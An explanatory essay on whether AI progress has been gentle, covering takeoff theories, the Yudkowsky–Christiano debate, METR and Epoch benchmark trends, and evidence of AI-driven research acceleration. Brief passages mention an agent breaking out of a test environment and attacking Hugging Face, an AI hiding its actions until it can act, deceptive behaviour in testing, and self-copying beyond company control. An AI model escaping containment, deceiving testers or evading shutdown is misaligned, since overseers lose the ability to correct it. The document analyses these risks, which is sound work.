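# Has AI progress been gentle so far, and what would make it harder to manage?

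## What it means to call AI progress gentle

A "gentle singularity" is a gradual and manageable arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced the phrase in June 2025. "Singularity" is an older word, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise, for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technology starts to change faster than anyone can foresee. Whether AI progress up to December 2026 has been gentle depends a good deal on what "gentle" means, and the people who argue about it have used the word in quite different ways.

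### Altman's essay

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He noted that life still looked ordinary. People still died of disease, robots did not walk the streets, and most people did not spend the day talking to AI, even though hundreds of millions relied on ChatGPT. He expected this to keep feeling normal because people get used to advances. Someone who marvels that a program can write a good paragraph soon wonders when it will write a good novel. He wrote that an exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asked readers to consider how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020.

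Altman expected progress to be fast. In the same essay he predicted systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He acknowledged that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, and that whole classes of jobs would disappear. But he thought that living through these changes would probably "feel impressive but manageable". To address the dangers, he proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. James Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster technological growth, remarked in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman is hardly a disinterested observer, and read the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as to inform.

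A year later Altman went further, saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, cites an objection from Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group that a real singularity would need AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, and that no such AI existed. The article also points out that Altman uses the term loosely. Kurzweil meant an unmistakable break. If the transformation can instead begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, almost any new capability can be taken as a further sign of it, and it is hard to say what observation would prove Altman wrong.

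### Two critics

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treated the ordinariness of life in 2025 as almost no evidence that AI progress would stay gentle. He called it the "calm before the storm", since nobody had built superintelligence yet and it could not have disrupted daily life. He added that life was calm partly because people did not know what the existing models could do, so a lot of disruption was already on its way. His argument is a good reason not to assume the future will resemble the present, but it does not by itself show that a storm is coming.

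Altman wrote that people can adapt to almost anything, and gave the change in jobs after the industrial revolution as his example. Mowshowitz answers that nobody adapts to a decapitation, and that no amount of adapting would let people compete with something sufficiently more capable. Earlier machines were tools, and people who lost work to them found other work, but an AI that does everything better would do the new work too. In chess, his example, people first beat the machines and then lost to them. For a short while a human and a machine playing together were stronger than either alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. Altman's plan includes "solve alignment" but gives no method for doing it. Mowshowitz also doubts that the plan's parts fit together, because if every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants, it's unclear how much freedom individual users would have, or who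 decides what the collective wants.

Nate Silver, the statistician and political forecaster, argues that if AI has anything like the effect on work that its makers predict, the political consequences will be profound and unpredictable. The industrial revolution is an awkward precedent for Altman, since it brought unrest and revolutions along with new jobs. In an interview on Silver's site, *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley said that the backlash against AI had become much more intense over the previous six months, and mentioned attempts on Altman's life and students booing graduation speakers who brought up AI. This is one observer's impression, not a measurement, but Altman's essay mostly passes over such backlash, which can make for a very rough decade even if society adapts in the long run.

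### Five tests

Altman asks whether daily life stays bearable, Mowshowitz asks whether people would survive their mistakes, and Silver asks whether politics can withstand the strain. The same year of progress can be gentle by one of these standards and not by another. Gentle progress can be defined strictly enough to check: its speed is tolerable, it makes no large jumps, warning signs appear before harm does, society can absorb its effects, and people can still stop and undo their mistakes.

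*Speed* matters relative to response time, which is how long developers, firms or governments need to notice a new capability or problem and act on it. Electricity was gentle by this measure because its effects came slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and staff checked. According to the report, American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, and managers had all that time to rearrange their plants. The report also includes a small example of AI progress that was too fast by this measure. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual review, needed two extra updates in the autumn of 2025 because capabilities had moved faster than its yearly cycle.

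Progress is *smooth* when it has no sudden jumps. Chess programs improved gradually for decades, whereas DeepMind's AlphaGo jumped well ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs.

*Warning* means that a small version of a problem appears before the large one. For example, if a model attempts a clumsy deception during testing and gets caught without harming anyone, its developers can study what happened. A large problem can also arrive without a smaller one first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example in an online debate, pointing out that no news story one tenth as large had appeared a year earlier (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

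The personal computer is a fair example of a technology that passes the *absorption* test. Scott Alexander, a writer on AI and psychiatry, estimates in *My AI Opinions* that most jobs took about 20 years to adopt computers after they became invaluable for those jobs. That gave workers time to retrain or retire. If the same change took two years, whole occupations could vanish before schools or tax systems adapted, and progress would fail the test even if everyone ended up richer.

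*Correctability* means that people can still turn an AI system off and repair the damage. OpenAI could still shut its models down in July 2026, after an agent running on two of them broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It could not have done so if the agent had first copied itself to computers outside the company's control.

Altman's essay is mainly relevant to absorption. On correctability, Altman hopes that people will "learn and adapt quickly" after things go wrong, which assumes that they will still be able to.

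### What counts as a takeoff

Altman's term "takeoff" refers to the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote in the abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what design principles they would use.

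Good's definition leaves out how long the explosion would last. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, or "takeoff", by its length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff by its effect on the economy instead of by the machine itself. In his sense, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.) Takeoff is fast if output goes straight from ordinary growth to doubling within a year.

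The word "slow" is misleading here. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts the present doubling time of world output at about 25 years, which is growth of about 2.8% a year. In Christiano's slow takeoff, output first doubles in four years, growing about 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate. Growth then speeds up until output doubles in a single year. Christiano would call a transition that takes a few years "slow" and Bostrom would call it "moderate", but most people living through it would probably not use either word.

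The historical record gives the criterion some support. The research project AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in n years without having first doubled over a period of 4n years. It found one such case between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. Every later acceleration, including the industrial revolution, passed through the kind of intermediate stage that Christiano expects. However, estimates of Stone Age output are very rough, and none of these accelerations involved machines that do research.

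Others measure takeoff by the work that AI can do. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long the move would take from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve can still report different takeoff speeds if one measures AI's capabilities and the other measures its effect on the economy.

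### Fast is not the same as sudden, and invented is not the same as used

Progress is continuous when it stays near its earlier trend, and discontinuous when it jumps years ahead of the trend at once. Either kind can follow a steep or a shallow trend. Alexander imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, and anyone with the right graph could have drawn the line in advance, but nobody has that graph until afterwards.

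Something like this happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text, successive GPT models mostly continued the existing trend, as the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out in the discussion of Alexander's essay. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 had also gained abilities that no one could have predicted from the Penn Treebank results. Both were right, so a claim that progress is smooth needs a stated measure, and it is much more useful if that measure tracks something people care about.

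The other distinction is between a capability and its diffusion, meaning its spread into work, products and institutions. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workflows start to use it; and when its effects begin to show in productivity, employment or national security. The gaps between them vary widely. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while electricity took decades to alter factories. This comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI spreads, because opening an account is much easier than reorganising a firm. But the gaps may shrink, because a sufficiently capable AI could help organisations adopt it.

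Sarma and colleagues say some researchers are particularly worried that AI capabilities could improve quickly but spread slowly. Outsiders would see very little of the progress until a company decided to release what it had. For a time, society might then absorb AI progress easily but have little warning of what was coming.

The mismatch can also make the economic yardstick misleading, as *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. In an invented case, AI makes up 0.01% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stands still. After three years, total output is only about 10% higher than at the start. It grows by about 80% in the fourth year and becomes more than five times as large in the fifth. The first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though the AI sector followed the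 same smooth exponential throughout.

### What drives progress, and how it could feed on itself

Developers use computation, algorithms and data to improve AI models. They can increase computation by using more or better chips, or by running them for longer. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of computation. Data is the text, images and worked examples it learns from. Researchers often combine computation and algorithms into effective compute, which is the training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

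Each input can run short. Chips and power stations take time to build. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the stock of good public text written by people some time between 2026 and 2032, and it's an open question how far AI-generated text can replace it.

In recursive self-improvement, the modern form of Good's loop, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. People worry most about the point at which AI does all or nearly all of the work, but milder forms come earlier. Altman called the use of existing tools to build better ones a "larval version" of the process, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided.

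Each discovery in such a loop makes the AI a somewhat better researcher, which should bring the next discovery sooner, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, which delays the next one. Progress keeps accelerating, in what is called an intelligence explosion, only if the first effect continues to outweigh the second. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought says that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. But some researchers expect a decade or more between AI that can do all AI research and true superintelligence, because the remaining ideas get harder or because experiments have to wait for hardware.

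### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected

The best-known argument on this question is between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay line by line and then debated it with him.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an excellent version of a technology, somebody usually builds a worse one that is already useful. By the same reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. So he expected weaker systems to change the world visibly, and alarm many people, years before superintelligence. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

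Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but did not think they would matter much. In the 2021 exchange, he wrote that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year and then everybody to die within seconds. One reason was that regulators hold up useful products, so early AI may barely register in economic statistics. Another was that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will lie low, while one that can hide everything will act, so a small gain in skill completely changes its behaviour. He also argued that feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron sets off an average of k further neutrons. Over 10,000 generations, k = 0.999 reduces the original population to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size, while k = 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000 times. Alexander did not think the comparison carried over very well, since an AI's past improvements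 don't decay as neutrons do, and any system that can reliably improve itself is in some sense already above the threshold.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. Yudkowsky took this to show that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in that direction lay unused until humans came upon them. AI companies, he argued, constantly select for usefulness and would pick up such gains along the way. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He had already tried to get beyond analogies in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by asking what returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself, and he thought Christiano was assuming that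 those returns would be smooth.

A gradual takeoff isn't necessarily safer than a sudden one. As Alexander describes it, the gradual takeoff Christiano expects would leave time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but ordinary political and commercial competition would decide the outcome, with nobody in charge. The sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expects would leave no time for either, and the outcome would depend entirely on whoever reached powerful AI first.

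The two views are also hard to tell apart while growth is steady, because Christiano predicts steady growth and Yudkowsky predicts it until the end. Years of smooth trends therefore fit both views and favour Christiano's only modestly. A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence for Christiano. A large jump in an ability that many companies were already spending heavily to improve would be evidence against him. He attributed AlphaGo's leap to a lack of interest and investment in the years before it, and expected far fewer such leaps once investment increased.

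## Benchmark trends: how fast and how smooth progress has been

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare them. Benchmarks are mainly relevant to two of the five tests of gentle progress, speed and smoothness. The argument relies mostly on two measures, the time horizon published by the non-profit evaluator METR and the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Both show progress speeding up since 2024. It is harder to say whether progress has also jumped, and the answer depends heavily on what is measured.

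### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right. A percentage stops at 100, and it's hard to say what a rise from 60% to 70% means for anyone's work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed using the time a skilled person needs for the same task, which has no upper limit.

METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in the professionals' successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses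 estimates. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got credit without doing the work.

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, using natural logarithms, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

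Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced member of the team might finish it much sooner.

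### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The published version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

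Task length used to double every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. It now doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. Over three years, the old pace would take a model from one-hour tasks to 35-hour tasks, and the new pace would take it to tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. This is very fast compared with the time it takes to respond. At the new pace, a government that reviewed its AI rules once a year would find at each review that the best models could handle tasks about ten times as long as at the previous one.

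The best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later. That is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is slightly slower than METR's estimate but much faster than the old trend, which would have reached only about seven hours. The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27-hour horizon on a new and harder set of tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times and including failed attempts, which METR leaves out. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. This is to be expected, because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor changes the horizons but not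 the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change both. This could happen if, for example, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so they must have passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024. The doublings since then have been harder, which makes the recent figures more impressive.

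Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this guess was much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, only a little above her January guess. The new tasks may be harder than the old ones, but she may also have overreacted in March to one noisy measurement, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

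### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's trend comes from a single kind of work. Epoch's index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's review of the evidence, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Few models have taken every test, and 50% on a hard test shows more ability than 50% on an easy one, so Epoch uses item response theory instead of averaging the raw scores. This method from exam design estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. The predicted score is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that share no benchmarks can still go on one scale if each shares some with a third, much as chess ratings can rank players who have never played each other. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5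 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Todd reports that, by Epoch's dating, a new, faster trend on the index began in early 2024, and he adds that many people were then saying AI had hit a wall. If even people who follow the field closely can miss an acceleration as it happens, a smooth curve drawn afterwards isn't much evidence that anyone had warning at the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve only to the earlier results, then checked how well it predicted the next six months. Three measures had clearly sped up: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined score for mathematics. For these, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for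 ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the pace rose once and then held steady or is still rising. They also don't show the cause, because over the same few months developers started both to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass some check, and to let models use more computation on each answer.

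### Mythos on two indices

An index that averages many benchmarks can rise smoothly even when one ability improves suddenly. If a model were a year ahead of trend on one of 37 equally weighted benchmarks and on trend on the rest, the average would be about ten days ahead. The nearest thing to a real example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations.

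Anthropic keeps its own version of the capabilities index, which adds internal benchmarks. Todd calculates that Mythos represented about six months of progress on that version, though it came only two months after Opus 4.6. On Epoch's version, outside estimates put Mythos close to the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more "agentic" tasks, where a model works through many steps on its own, while the upper end of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. If that's right, Mythos made a jump in the skills most useful for AI research that didn't show up in Epoch's broader index.

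But a reader of Todd's article pointed out that both figures come from Anthropic's data. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos, so someone had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. On this account, the figures differ mainly because they compare Mythos with different models, not because they use different tests. Todd notes that Anthropic's earlier models had lagged on the index, so a large gain over them may have done little more than bring the company level with its competitors.

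It was also unclear in April whether Mythos was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic estimated that the slope had increased by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The estimate was this sensitive to the starting point because there were only a few data points. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the earlier trend. Todd leaned towards a one-off jump, either because Anthropic was catching up or because it had trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

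Later models have made it less likely that Mythos was only a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. But he reports that when the company's unreleased models are included, progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits well. This combination of a jump and faster progress seems the most plausible account, though it rests on a handful of models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the faster pace to AI's help with research, but Anthropic redacted most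 of the evidence for this.

If a model makes six months of progress in two months, it is four months ahead of the trend, which is far too little to count as discontinuous. But at the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete slightly more than doubles in four months, and few institutions can bring their plans forward by four months at short notice.

### Jumps that depend on the measure

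People were arguing about sudden jumps in ability long before Mythos. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better. If abilities appear like this, nobody can tell from a small model what a bigger one will be able to do.

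Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the supposed cases in one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Raising p from 50% to 80% raises the score only from 0.1% to 11%, but raising p from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%, which looks like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the same models improved smoothly.

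They were right about the statistics, but abilities can still appear suddenly in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for eight correct digits out of ten. A long task likewise fails if the model makes a fatal mistake at any step. A model that makes one at 1 step in 100 has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. If the rate falls to 1 in 1,000, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, so something like this has probably been happening. Steady progress in the laboratory can therefore suddenly change which tasks users find worth handing over to a machine.

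Some other technologies have advanced in sudden jumps. AI Impacts examined a few dozen historical trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Its researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so jumps this large must be rarer in technology generally than in their sample. Some of the ten, such as the jump in ship size with the *Great Eastern*, happened simply because someone decided to build something far larger than anyone had before.

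The equivalent in AI would be a far larger training run. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought bigger runs and much more reinforcement learning might push the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The best public figure that month was GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that several runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. Progress had sped up only somewhat, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer term.

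That conclusion has mostly held up. The horizon rose to about five hours with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and about 12 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These are big steps, but Todd found that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the recent trend at a 50% success rate, and on or just below it at 80%. Mythos is the best candidate for a jump that came from size alone, and it moved progress forward by months. So far, large investments in AI have produced rapid progress without a leap like that of nuclear weapons, which slightly favours Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's.

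### Is the curve about to flatten?

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which climbs and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is steepest, fell on 6 June 2025. If that is right, progress had already been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared in February 2026.

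Ge and colleagues think one breakthrough, reasoning, produced most of the recent speed of progress. In a second model, they treat a time horizon as a base ability, which comes from more data and larger models, multiplied by a reasoning ability. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. The base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models arrived and took over as the source of growth. Reasoning was due to pass its own inflection point in June 2026. After that, the horizon would level off without another breakthrough.

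The single sigmoid fits far better than METR's exponential on their measure of error, 27 against 340. The comparison favours the sigmoid, because they chose it to minimise that error, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. They say the two fits are not directly comparable. METR's more basic objection is that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the early data can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

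Results since then count heavily against the single sigmoid. It is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were about two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had already reached about five. Opus 4.6 came out a few days before the paper, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, while horizons of 27 hours are far above it.

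The two-part model is harder to rule out. METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown, but June 2026 is recent, and a trend fitted to a long run of models responds slowly to a change at the end. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. It predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation, because a company can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once. There was no sign of the drop by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

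Ge and colleagues' argument is also hard to disprove, because they could attribute any continued growth to a new breakthrough. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast of their own, and on that narrower point they are persuasive. Epoch's analysis also found that reasoning models marked a distinct break. When a trend is made up of separate advances, the next one may not come, or it may be bigger than those before it.

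### What benchmarks can't show

Good benchmarks don't last long. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the top level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its extremely hard mathematics problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 can still show that a model is very good at such problems, but it can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from one that is ten times better.

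METR has had the same trouble. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Harder tasks take a lot of labor to make. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. The measurements therefore become less reliable as models become more capable, which makes benchmarks less useful for warning of a sudden change.

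*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Without such units, Lewis says, it makes little sense to call progress "exponential" or a new model a "big leap" as if these were facts about capability itself. The same series of models improves exponentially on METR's scale and roughly in a straight line on Epoch's. Lewis is right that we can learn little from the shape of a curve alone. The objection applies less to time horizons than to most measures, because an hour of skilled work has a price in money however intelligence should be measured.

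Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning needs automatic checks too, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Epoch found acceleration on three measures that lean heavily on programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on, although Epoch also had too little early data to be sure of the result. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added open-ended work, and that models were weaker where this work called for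 judgment.

Real jobs show the same gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, AI agents at OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though a model with a 27-hour horizon ought to complete such tasks easily.

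Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. The true ratios could be a good deal smaller, because he inferred the benchmark figures from Epoch's index instead of measuring them, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the tenfold yearly growth on METR's chart will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is taking over AI developers' work.

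## Inside measurements: whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies have better evidence than any public benchmark on whether AI is speeding up AI research. They know how their unreleased models score, how much computation they use and how much their researchers rely on AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic shared an unusual amount of this information with METR. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current speed-up came from AI. If that is right, recursive self-improvement has begun in a mild form, with people still in charge of the research.

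Research uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster the models themselves improve. Uplift can be large while acceleration is small, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking.

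### What METR measured

A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not test the unreleased models or ask to.

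The records included the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each model, so METR could put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Anyone who follows only product launches will miss models that researchers are already using to build the next ones.

METR compared two periods on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

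The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend may be the better guide.

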